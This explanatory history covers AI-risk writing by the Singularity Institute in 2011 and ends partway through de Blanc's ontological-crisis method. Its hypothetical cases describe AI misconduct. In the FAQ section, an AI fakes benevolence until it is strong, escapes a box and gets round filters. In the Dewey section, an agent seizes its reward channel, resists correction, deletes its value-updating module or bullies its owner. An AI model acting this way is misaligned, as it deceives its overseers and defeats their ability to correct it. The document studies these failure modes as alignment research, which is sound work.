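# What the Singularity Institute Wrote in 2011: Papers, Introductions and Drafts on AI Risk

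## The Singularity Institute in 2011 and its introductions for newcomers

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit concerned with what machines smarter than people might do and how to build one safely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In early 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year, and much of its work was not research. It held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about a thousand people, and it recruited through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where its staff also posted drafts for comment. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its executive director wrote that it had worked largely on movement-building (finding supporters and possible researchers)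 in its first twelve years.

Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser did much of the institute's writing in 2011. In February, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell talked to Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows program, and took notes on what the first three were doing. Yudkowsky was turning his long series of online essays on rationality into two marketable books. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, wherever they might fit. The notes don't mention Muehlhauser because he moved to the Bay Area only in April. The institute then hired him as a researcher and made him executive director in November. He later complained, in the comments under Louie Helm's *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), that Murray had represented the institute's positions badly.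 Karnofsky replied that he had included corrections from two of the institute's officers. The complaint was mostly about funding plans, and the notes were accurate about Yudkowsky's books. By December he had finished a proposal for the first, *The Science of Changing Your Mind*, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012).

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, partly explains why so small a group spent time on introductions. It lists public-facing research as the top priority for 2011 and 2012, because such research would advance the mission directly and would also make the institute more credible, helping it raise money and attract talented researchers. (Karnofsky had told Murray in February that he saw few impressive achievements.) The plan also calls for more introductory material on the website.

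Before Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April, he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly because short, well-referenced answers would save it from handling the same questions repeatedly. He changed his mind about journals after the move, as he explained in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), but he still favoured written answers. In December he told a reader that research was slow partly because nobody had yet clearly summarised even the basics, so he was writing "platform" documents first.

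### What the institute wrote in 2011, and when it came out

Publication dates are a poor guide to when this work was written. MIRI's publications list has only three papers under 2011, and it lists several works that Muehlhauser wrote or began that year under 2013, some with new titles. Muehlhauser (2011) posted the second draft of one of them, a survey chapter on the intelligence explosion, on LessWrong as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*.

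| When | What | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Peter de Blanc, "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" | Went online as a paper that month |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures" | Appeared in the proceedings of the AGI 2011 conference |
| 2011 | Daniel Dewey, "Learning What to Value" | Appeared in the same proceedings |
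| By August 2011 | Muehlhauser, "Singularity FAQ" | Became the "Intelligence Explosion FAQ"; on MIRI's list under 2013 |
| August 2011 | Strategic plan | Went out as an institute document |
| Late 2011 | Muehlhauser and others, drafts of a "Friendly AI FAQ" | Went up on LessWrong piece by piece |
| Before December 2011 | Muehlhauser, "Facing the Singularity", chapters 1–4 | Part of a book on MIRI's list under 2013 |
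| 3 December 2011 | Muehlhauser and Salamon, second draft of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Came out in a Springer volume in 2013 |
| December 2011 | "Facing the Singularity", chapters 5–10 | Five more chapters followed in 2012 |
| December 2011 | Muehlhauser, "So You Want to Save the World" and two other articles | Appeared on LessWrong |

In the winter appeal that Helm posted, the institute gave a higher count of three chapters for the Springer volume and four other research papers. The chapters are probably the three that MIRI now lists under 2013: the survey, a piece on machine ethics by Muehlhauser and Helm, and one by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. When the book came out in April 2013, MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013) listed four chapters by its researchers and associates, but the fourth was an abridgement of an essay that Yudkowsky had published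 in 2008. The appeal described the chapters as written, but according to MIRI's progress report, Muehlhauser and Salamon were still working on the survey in December.

### The Singularity FAQ

Muehlhauser's list of frequently asked questions appeared on the institute's website sometime between January and August 2011. The August plan cites it as a model for further introductory material, and the winter appeal lists it among the year's accomplishments. Muehlhauser thanked Shulman and Salamon for help with the early drafts.

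The version now online is a different text. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* is marked as up to date as of 2013 and was last changed in November 2015. MIRI also added the new title to its older pages. Its *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) now credits the institute with an "Intelligence Explosion FAQ", while Helm's copy of the same appeal still has "Singularity FAQ". One has to look for the 2011 wording in quotations from the time. A blogger copied the opening in Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101*, and readers quoted and criticized individual sentences when Muehlhauser announced the *Singularity FAQ* on LessWrong.

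In that original opening Muehlhauser separated three things that people meant by "Singularity":

- an intelligence explosion, in which machines smarter than people design still smarter machines;
- an "event horizon", beyond which people can no longer predict the future, because minds unlike theirs are shaping it;
- accelerating change, in which technological progress feeds on itself and keeps speeding up.

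He pointed out that the three might support or contradict one another, and chose the first as his subject. The live page begins with only the first and quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could.

The loop begins when people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI. It improves its own design faster than they could, and the improved machine is even better at making improvements. In the 2011 wording, this continues until the process loses steam, and by then it may have produced a superintelligence. MIRI's page uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. "Intelligence"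 itself means an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg. These definitions don't settle whether each round of improvement yields enough to drive the next. That is a question of evidence, which the survey chapter covers.

The live page has four parts, and the original probably had the same arrangement, since the section numbers readers cited in 2011 match the live page. The first part is short and covers the basics. The second covers how likely an intelligence explosion is, and the third covers its possible consequences, good and bad. The fourth and longest is about Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose effect on humanity is good and stays good after it has improved itself.

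Most of that fourth part lists proposals a newcomer might make and explains why each would fail. One is to keep the machine in a box with no internet access, but its makers would get more out of it by letting it out, it might persuade them to do so, and other laboratories would soon build other machines. Another is to add filters that block harmful actions, but the machine would treat the filters as obstacles and be more skilled than the people who designed them. A better proposal is to put the ban on harm inside the machine's goals, so that it has no wish to get round the ban, but someone has to define harm. If harm means pain, the machine could rewire people so that they feel none. A list of forbidden acts would not be enough either, just as a cake recipe can't consist only of things to leave out. The idea underlying all these objections is the complexity of value, the claim that what people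 care about has no short description from which the rest follows.

#### What early readers objected to

Many of the LessWrong comments were about wording, and Muehlhauser accepted many of them. He had written that an AI designed to minimise human suffering "would" simply kill all humans, but the live page has "might". He also fixed his list of predicted dates after a reader noticed that it mixed different events. What the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected by 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060.

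Another reader thought he was going too fast for outsiders, many of whom do not know that a copied brain could run far faster than the original. In response, he added a parenthesis explaining that computer circuits communicate much faster than neurons. It is still in the entry on whole brain emulation (a computer copy of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking), next to an arithmetic error. According to the live text, an emulation running at a million times normal speed could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. At that speed, it would do less than twelve days of thinking in a second, and 31 years would require a speed-up of a billion. The number may have come from the roughly 31 seconds the emulation would need to do a year of thinking.

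Muehlhauser gave less ground on machine learning. The FAQ warns that a machine which learns morality from examples may pick up the wrong rule, and the live page illustrates this with a parable. Researchers train a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it does perfectly on the pictures they held back for testing. It later fails because it had learned to recognise the weather: all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. The critic called this a textbook error and a bad match for a fundamental problem. Muehlhauser replied that a textbook error nobody had solved was a good match. The critic answered that people solve it routinely, which is why it is in the textbooks. The critic was right about ordinary practice, where someone notices the failure and collects better pictures. But that remedy depends on being able to test the program again and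 correct it. The live page argues elsewhere that a weak AI could do well to fake benevolence until it is strong, in which case further testing might not reveal the problem.

The same critic disliked a remark that an AI's eventual goals may be hard to predict, and wrote that designers set goals rather than predict them. Muehlhauser answered that in many designs they can't set them. The live page gives brain emulations, evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples of designs with no place to insert a goal such as friendliness.

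The best exchange in the thread was about one sentence, which said that a machine that understood harm as thwarting human desires could rewire those desires. A reader objected that if people want to keep their desires, rewiring them would thwart a desire and break the rule. The first reply was that such wishes could not stop a superintelligence that fully understood the brain. The objector rightly said that this missed the point, because the question was what the rule forbids, not whether people could defend themselves. Muehlhauser rewrote the section for clarity but kept the sentence.

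A third participant did better by asking how to write the rule as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that the agent tries to maximize. There were three ways to do this.

The function might score each possible future by the desires of the people living in *that* future. The easiest way to get a high score would then be to change people so that they are easy to satisfy. People do not want this now, but that would not lower the score, because they would be content afterwards.

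The function might instead use a snapshot of everyone's desires at the moment the machine starts, which would protect those desires but also freeze them permanently. The objector replied that people also want to be free to change their minds. The answer was that the machine would then have a reason to steer people towards desires that are easy to satisfy, perhaps just by talking to them very persuasively.

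The remaining option was to keep the function up to date, with a module that reads people's current desires and replaces the old function with a new one. For example, world X might score 10 by today's function, U1, and 6 by tomorrow's, U2, while world Y scores 7 by U1 and 9 by U2. If the machine keeps the module, its future self will pursue U2 and bring about Y, but if it deletes the module, its future self will pursue U1 and bring about X. The machine makes this decision using U1, by which X scores higher, so it deletes the module and ends up with the frozen snapshot.

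That argument is sound on its own terms, but it depends on the updating module sitting outside the utility function, so that nothing in U1 gives the machine a reason to value being corrected. An agent whose utility function already treated human desires as something to learn would face a different choice. For such an agent, the argument does not refute the objector's instinct that a well-made rule could protect itself.

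Late in the year, Muehlhauser and a few others began a larger FAQ on Friendly AI. In his index post, *Friendly AI FAQ drafts*, he promised brief answers, though some would be much longer than those in the first FAQ, and invited comments on each piece as it appeared.

### Facing the Singularity

Unlike a FAQ, the online book "Facing the Singularity" was for people who did not yet see why they should ask questions about the subject. It had its own website. Muehlhauser later renamed it *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, and its contents page now shows fifteen chapters. MIRI's progress report lists the six he wrote in December 2011, chapters five to ten. The first four were therefore in place before that month, and the last five date from 2012.

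The book comes to machines slowly, opening with *My Own Story*, in which Muehlhauser describes losing his Christian faith and starting a popular atheist blog. He learned from this loss that he could be very confident of things without evidence, so he became interested in how people reason badly. That interest led him around mid-2010 to LessWrong, where he came across Good's paragraph. It seemed clearly true to him because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that changed his mind, and soon quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

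The chapters follow roughly the same path. Three chapters on what rationality is, including "Why Spock is Not Rational" and "The Laws of Thought", come after the personal story. "The Crazy Robot's Rebellion" covers errors in human judgment, such as people's willingness to pay hardly any more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. "Not Built to Think About AI" applies that lesson to the book's real subject, and the seventh chapter, "Playing Taboo with 'Intelligence'", defines the word. "Plenty of Room Above Us" is the ninth chapter and "Don't Flinch Away" is the tenth. The chapters with the main claims about AI, "Value is Complex and Fragile", "Intelligence Explosion" and "The AI Problem, with Solutions", all date from 2012, so at the end of 2011 the site had the preparatory chapters but little of the argument itself.

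Muehlhauser says he starts with himself because who he is counts as some evidence about how far to trust him. The lessons in rationality serve a similar purpose, since a reader who has learned to distrust gut reactions is less likely to dismiss the later chapters for sounding like science fiction. But if human brains are bad at thinking about AI, the feeling that Good's paragraph is *obviously right* deserves as much suspicion as the feeling that it is absurd, and a week is a short time to spend checking it.

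Readers on LessWrong also warned that "it's like a religion" was already the most common complaint about the Singularity, and that opening with a story of lost faith followed by a new mission would invite it. Muehlhauser responds to the charge of fanaticism in the chapter itself. He writes that he could call it psychologizing that leaves the arguments untouched, but that he can't very well offer his life as evidence and then rule it out when it counts against him. He denies that the story fits exactly, admits to a taste for epic things, and asks readers to be very skeptical of him until they have seen the arguments.

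The sharpest substantive objection came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. The seventh chapter treated intelligence as a kind of efficiency, measured by how well an agent can steer the world towards what it prefers relative to the resources it uses. Tallinn preferred to say "given initial resources". Gaining resources is useful for almost any goal, so how much an agent has later depends partly on how capable it is. A program that starts on one computer and gains control of a thousand looks wasteful by the chapter's measure, but Tallinn's version would count that gain as a sign of great capability. Muehlhauser thought the point was fair, but he recorded it in the comments rather than the chapter because the qualification would break the flow.

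## Yudkowsky's paper on why an AI needs the detail of human values

Yudkowsky argued in a 2011 paper that no short rule captures what people care about, a point made more briefly in the FAQ for newcomers. The paper has two versions. The shorter one, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), takes up six pages in the proceedings of AGI 2011, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and includes a note that it is a much-shortened form of a longer paper. The institute put the longer version on its own website as "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", a title that roughly summarizes its conclusion.

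Both versions are for people who have just heard of Friendly AI. According to Yudkowsky, they often either propose a simple design they think would be enough or reply that "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. He thought the problem was solvable but not easy. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail, inherit them, and use them as a basis for "further normalization and reflection".

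That last phrase leaves room for improvement, because people have some values they would rather not have. A commenter called Roko gave an example in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, part of a discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier work. People are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and Roko thought most of the forum would gladly lose that trait. An AI that copied human values exactly would copy this trait too.

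### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from how programs work. The longer paper retells a story from a website about computer mistakes, in which a student's program kept printing zeroes because he had told it to print the totals before calculating them. He thought the computer should see the right order and rearrange his instructions. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine an AI similarly, as if a reasonable person inside it were reading the code and would hand it back if it looked wrong. He gave a shorter version of the argument, "The AI *is* the code," in his 2006 email *Re: Two draft papers*.

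*Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, a later essay on LessWrong, objects that this claim ignores what has made AI research so successful. The objection has some force, since machine learning systems do many things that nobody programmed line by line. But a weaker form of the claim still holds. The training procedure and the data determine what such a system does, and there is still no person inside it to correct it towards what the designers meant.

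Yudkowsky next argues that simple goals, taken to their limit, lead to results that nobody wants. In an earlier essay, *Fake Utility Functions*, he answered the suggestion that a superintelligence should maximize complexity, which would protect parental love because the bond between parent and child is complex. He replied that a machine looking for complexity would go on to check whether anything else was more complex. The person making the suggestion had started from parental love and worked back to a goal that seemed to include it.

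Human values look much more complex. The philosopher William Frankena compiled a long list of things that people value for their own sake, such as life, health, knowledge, beauty and friendship. According to *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, these could not be specified in one page of Python code. Nobody can prove this without first settling what makes a value judgment correct, as the entry acknowledges. For now, the claim rests on the number of items and the difficulty of defining even one of them in a way that excludes worthless imitations.

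Yudkowsky argues that an AI with most, but not all, human values would not produce most of the good, a claim known as the fragility of value. He has compared this to getting nine digits of a ten-digit phone number right, which doesn't connect you to someone nine-tenths like the person you wanted. One of his examples is boredom. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might search for the best experience and then repeat it for ever.

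In the LessWrong thread on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a reader answered the paper's example of boredom. He wrote that efficient machines would also behave as if bored, because exploring is useful, and that exploring a galaxy takes a very long time. This only postpones the problem, because a machine that explored only for usefulness would have no reason to do anything new once there was nothing useful left to find, while people would still want to. Boredom is a favourable example for Yudkowsky, though, since losing the taste for one kind of music, for instance, would hardly ruin a civilisation. His argument requires only that losing some values would be as damaging as losing boredom, and that nobody knows which ones.

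Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer people who dislike constraining an AI. Wanting future minds to develop freely is itself a human preference, and so is wanting them to be varied and interesting. An AI with some arbitrary goal would not share these preferences and might fill its part of the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky still makes this argument, now with Nate Soares, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they predict outcomes that would horrify even someone who welcomed weird alien civilisations.

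Regular readers of LessWrong already knew nearly all of this. One wrote in the thread that it was "Mostly stuff we've heard before", but agreed that it was useful to have it in one place. The point about programs comes from Yudkowsky's "Ghosts in the Machine" (2008), and the boredom example comes from his "Value is Fragile" (2009).

### The burning building

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* works through a simple goal in more detail. In its example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You have a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and does not understand English.

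You can set the chance of a reset separately for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99% of the time. So you identify your mother from a photograph and make a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

This is an excellent result by the rule you gave the Pump. You could add a rule against exploding the building, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The Pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it steers away from any future in which someone presses the button. In the story, a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

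You wanted your mother alive, not just far away, and you wanted her unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with her family and friends. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of another person, unless perhaps that person was a murderer, and so on. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He thinks a finite description would reproduce all your judgments, but it would be long, and you can't tell in advance which parts of it a particular rescue will need.

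The essay exempts genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A device that could only unlock doors and call the fire brigade would do little harm, even if its goal were to increase your mother's distance from the fire. The danger comes from having many ways to grant the wish, so the argument is most worrying if AI becomes powerful quickly. The survey chapter discusses whether it will.

### Hibbard and the smiley faces

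The paper also cites Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more powerful machines as their goal. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

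Hibbard thought this was unfair. Yudkowsky had presented Hibbard's proposal alongside the story of the tank detector that learned to recognise the weather, but Hibbard had never suggested using a neural network of that kind. In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns to do whatever earns it reward, with one particular algorithm. He also argued that a machine intelligent enough to rule the galaxy could tell a person from a smiley face.

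Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, but answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as somebody else would. He later set out this answer for LessWrong readers in *Magical Categories*. Suppose the training pictures include three smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, marked negative. Later the machine comes across a molecular smiley face. The rule "smiles on human faces" fits all the training pictures, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", and nothing in the new object settles which rule is right.

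The number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into two groups. The rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises. While it is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that by the time it can make them, it will give the programmers' frantic frowns little weight compared with a vast number of tiny smiles.

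Hibbard replied in the same email thread (2006) that Yudkowsky had to choose: either reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence and the machine is no threat, or it can and the machine will learn human categories as people do, who agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human. Hibbard had also changed his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, instead of relying on a fixed detector.

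He was right that counting the possible rules does not show which one a learner will choose. Children face the same huge number of rules and mostly end up agreeing with adults. But a machine may learn what people call human and still be rewarded for something else. The 2004 design tries to solve this problem by rewarding agreement. Yudkowsky thought it had the same problem, because the design would still have to specify that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" do not count as people agreeing.

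*Magical Categories* has a better version of the example, in which the detector picks out exactly the human smiles that Hibbard would. The machine behaves well as long as pleasing people is its only way of making them smile. Once it has the power, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and makes copies of them, which better face recognition would not prevent.

Hibbard later agreed that his 2001 design would fail, though for a different reason from Yudkowsky's. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He noted that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had described the general problem, as had Dewey, whose AGI 2011 paper treats it formally. He still thought the smiley-face claim was wrong, but called it moot.

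Other critics were less specific. A comment copied into the LessWrong thread accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man, on the grounds that nobody seriously believed trivial goals would be enough, and that even Hibbard had something complex in mind when he wrote of keeping people happy. Hibbard probably did, but his design didn't include it, and the paper is about the problem of getting it into the design. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects that arguments like Yudkowsky's use a strange definition of intelligence. The definition may be strange, but it is the one the FAQ gives: skill at achieving goals in many environments. By that definition, an AI could be highly intelligent and still have the goal of making smiley faces.

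### Complex values, simple futures and self-knowledge

The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* distinguishes complex values from complex outcomes, which the title of the longer paper makes easy to confuse. An agent with complex values may still choose a simple future. Suppose someone's utility function is U = f + a + k + p, for friendship, art, knowledge and pleasure. The first three can never contribute more than 10 each, while p has no upper limit. When resources are scarce, all four matter. With a galaxy's resources, friendship, art and knowledge can add at most 30 in total and pleasure can add millions, so the best future consists almost entirely of pleasure.

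Few people would accept that function as their own, but it means that a dull-looking future doesn't by itself prove that an AI had the wrong values. Yudkowsky relies on readers being repelled by paperclips and endless repetition. Their reaction is evidence about what they value now, before the reflection that he also wants the AI to carry out.

One can also draw a more hopeful conclusion from his premises. If nobody can write human values down, an AI has to work out its final goals from evidence, and it must be able to reason about them, much as people do when they try to make their aims consistent. Such a machine sounds more like a moral thinker than a maker of paperclips. It does seem that it would have to reason about its goals, but whether this leads to good results depends on what the reasoning starts from and what can correct it. A machine could make its aims consistent and still be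 wrong about what its designers meant by "smile".

Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter on machine ethics, a companion to the survey, supports Yudkowsky's premise with evidence about people. They thought that giving an AI human goals before it outgrew human control might be the only lasting solution, but that it would be hard, partly because people don't know their own values very well. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

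The chapter also uses neuroeconomics, the study of how brains weigh options, to question whether choices come from one neat set of values. All this is good evidence against simply asking people what they want and programming in the answer. It is weaker evidence that values are complex, since people could also be wrong about simple values.

### What language models have changed

In 2011 no program could have explained what was wrong with exploding the building, but language models trained on huge amounts of human writing now do it easily. Some LessWrong writers think this seriously weakens the paper's argument. They say that people still can't write their values down formally, but that a machine has learned a reasonable approximation from data, roughly as Hibbard expected.

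In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay on wishes. He complained that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump in the essay is not an AI. He said the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters because someone has to get an AI to *want* all that complexity.

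His older writing mostly supports his claim, since he told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell smiles from smiley faces. But in *Magical Categories* he also called the real problem "one of communication". He meant the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data could fully mark out. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to think about her case, because nobody was on life support then.

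Language models are trained on text about the Schiavo case and many other hard cases, including the arguments on each side. They have learned far more of these boundaries from human examples than Yudkowsky led readers to expect in 2008.

The LessWrong wiki's entry, also called *Complexity of value*, gives a reason to expect trouble with cases that nobody has written about. A machine that learns to answer factual questions on many subjects may pick up a general skill at finding the truth that also works on new subjects. If values have no general core that it can learn in the same way, its good behaviour on familiar problems is a poorer guide to its behaviour on very different ones.

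Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting holds even without gaps like these. A swindler can understand his victim's wishes perfectly and still cheat him. A capable machine could likewise see that it was not doing what its makers wanted and have no reason to care.

A model that judges outcomes well is still useful, because engineers can have it score another system's behaviour and train that system on the scores. AI companies already do something like this. It is essentially Hibbard's 2001 proposal with a far better detector, and it has the same weakness. Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong, and the trained system may come to pursue high scores more than the things they were supposed to measure.

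An Outcome Pump that used a language model to score outcomes would probably not blow up the building. But the Pump searches all possible futures for the one with the highest score, and a model that scores nearly every ordinary rescue correctly could still give that future the wrong score.

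## Two formal papers on an AI's goals, and the dispute over the institute's rigour

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can write human values down in full, but a machine might still be able to learn them. Daniel Dewey worked out what kind of agent could do that in a six-page paper for the same conference. A few months earlier, in May 2011, Peter de Blanc had written about a related problem, which was what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent stops believing in the things the goal is about.

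MIRI lists both papers as its own, but Dewey was a research associate, not a staff member. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, an announcement on LessWrong, associates had no salary, though the institute might pay for their travel to conferences. The support was not enough for anyone to do research full time. De Blanc gave the institute as his affiliation but did not state his role there.

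### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011) began *Learning What to Value* with reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the most total reward. People reward the agent when it does something they want, so it does what they want in order to get rewards. A sufficiently capable agent might find a better way to get them, such as taking control of the device that sends them. It would then have reason to stop anyone from taking the device back. More training would not change this, because the agent learns from training only what leads to reward.

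This is a strong objection to building an agent that chooses its actions to get reward, but it is weaker as a prediction about every system trained with rewards, since such a system may end up pursuing something other than reward.

One alternative is to give the agent a fixed utility function over everything it does and observes. The agent would usually have reason to protect this function, but someone would have to write it by hand.

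Dewey therefore proposed the value learner, an agent with many candidate utility functions that treats the right one as unknown. With his notation for histories shortened, it chooses its action a* by this rule:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P₁(h | e, a) × Σᵤ P₂(U | h) × U(h)

- e is the agent's experience so far, meaning its past actions and observations.
- a is an action it could take now, and argmaxₐ picks the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.
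- h is a complete history, from the agent's first action to its last observation. Σₕ adds up over all the histories that could follow.
- P₁(h | e, a) is the probability of that history, given the experience so far and the action.
- U is a candidate utility function, U(h) is the score it gives the history, and Σᵤ adds up over all the candidates.
- P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right candidate, given everything that happens in h.

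The last probability depends on the whole history h, not just on e. The agent scores each possible future using what it would have learned by the end of that future, so learning more before acting can be worthwhile.

Suppose, in an example that is not Dewey's, that a machine has to clear a desk covered in papers. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner wanting them all gone and 0.3 to the owner wanting to keep some. Throwing everything away scores 10 in the first case and −20 in the second, while putting everything in a box scores 4 in both. If the machine considered only the more likely case, it would throw the papers away. A value learner weighs both cases by their probability, so throwing the papers away has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and it chooses the box, which has an expected score of 4.

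Now suppose the machine can ask the owner first and get a reliable answer, but asking lowers its score by 1. It will throw the papers away if the owner wants them gone and box them otherwise, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2. It would therefore ask, even though nobody programmed it to consult people. But it would not ask if asking lowered its score by more than 4.2, and it would have less reason to ask the surer it was of the answer.

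This kind of agent was missing from the argument about the FAQ on LessWrong, in which a machine with a fixed utility function deleted the module meant to update that function. A value learner has no such reason to stop learning about values, because that learning is part of how it scores outcomes. However, it may have a reason to interfere with what it learns.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) helps to explain the danger. It defines "hedonistic" agents, which judge the future by whatever utility function they will have then, so they can do well by switching to one that is easy to satisfy. "Realistic" agents use their current function and take into account how a modified self would behave, so they generally have reason to leave the function alone. A value learner judges the future by its later *beliefs* about which function is right, so its safety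 depends on what can change those beliefs.

Suppose the machine could bully the owner into saying that everything may go, again losing 1 point. If P₂ treats any yes as conclusive, bullying guarantees a score of 10 − 1 = 9, better than the 7.2 for an honest question. If P₂ takes account of how the machine got its yes, the machine learns nothing from the answer, still has to box the papers, and ends up with 3. Dewey's equation allows either version of P₂. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent would interfere with their own value learning like this, and described an "indifferent" agent that would not.

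Dewey left the hardest part to the designers, who have to supply both the candidates and P₂. If they omit the right candidate, the machine may assign a very high probability to a wrong one. Even if they include it, they still have to say what counts as evidence for it. A person's behaviour is an obvious choice, but someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper, which is on MIRI's list, that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate such cases.

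The candidates also need a common scale. Dividing all the second candidate's scores by twenty doesn't change its preferences, but throwing the papers away without asking would then score 6.7, and asking first only about 6.3. The equation doesn't specify how to compare one candidate's points with another's. No real machine could add up over every possible future, either.

Soares later wrote about some of these difficulties for MIRI in *The Value Learning Problem*, which covers systems that learn values from labelled examples and systems that model what their operators want.

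The question of evidence was still open in 2025. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that people care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample. It proposes inferring some values from others, because it argues that human values have a rational structure which simple utility functions hide. If that is right, Dewey's list of separate candidates leaves out useful information. For example, knowing why someone keeps old letters can help a machine predict how they feel about old photographs.

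London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, examined why learning about values is worthwhile. They extended a standard theory of rational choice, which treats values as fixed, to cover people who refine their values, and proved a counterpart to the known result about the value of information. The desk example relies on the older result, since its machine is only learning what somebody else wants.

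### De Blanc's ontological crises

Dewey's utility functions score an agent's actions and observations, and an agent can sometimes get high-scoring observations by interfering with its own sensors. In November 2011 Hibbard, the critic in the smiley-face dispute, discussed Dewey's paper and this kind of self-deception in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He proposed that the utility function refer to the agent's model of the environment, which the agent would learn from experience. But the model changes as the agent learns, and it may stop containing the things the utility function refers to.

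de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. By an ontology he meant the agent's model of its environment, including the states it can be in and the things it contains. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers specified temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. Later the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. It needs some way to tell which quantum states count as the right temperature before it can plan anything.

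A goal that refers only to the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, would still apply after the change. De Blanc rejected this solution for much the same reason as Dewey. A reward only stands in for the changes that people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate whatever produces it.

His own method translates the old utility function into the new model. It works for models with a finite number of hidden states, in which actions move the agent between states and states produce observations, both with certain probabilities. A function called φ maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, also with certain probabilities. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to.

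To find φ, the method compares how the two models behave:

1. Take a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Let the old model predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with a second map, φ⁻¹, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare the observations that the two models predict.

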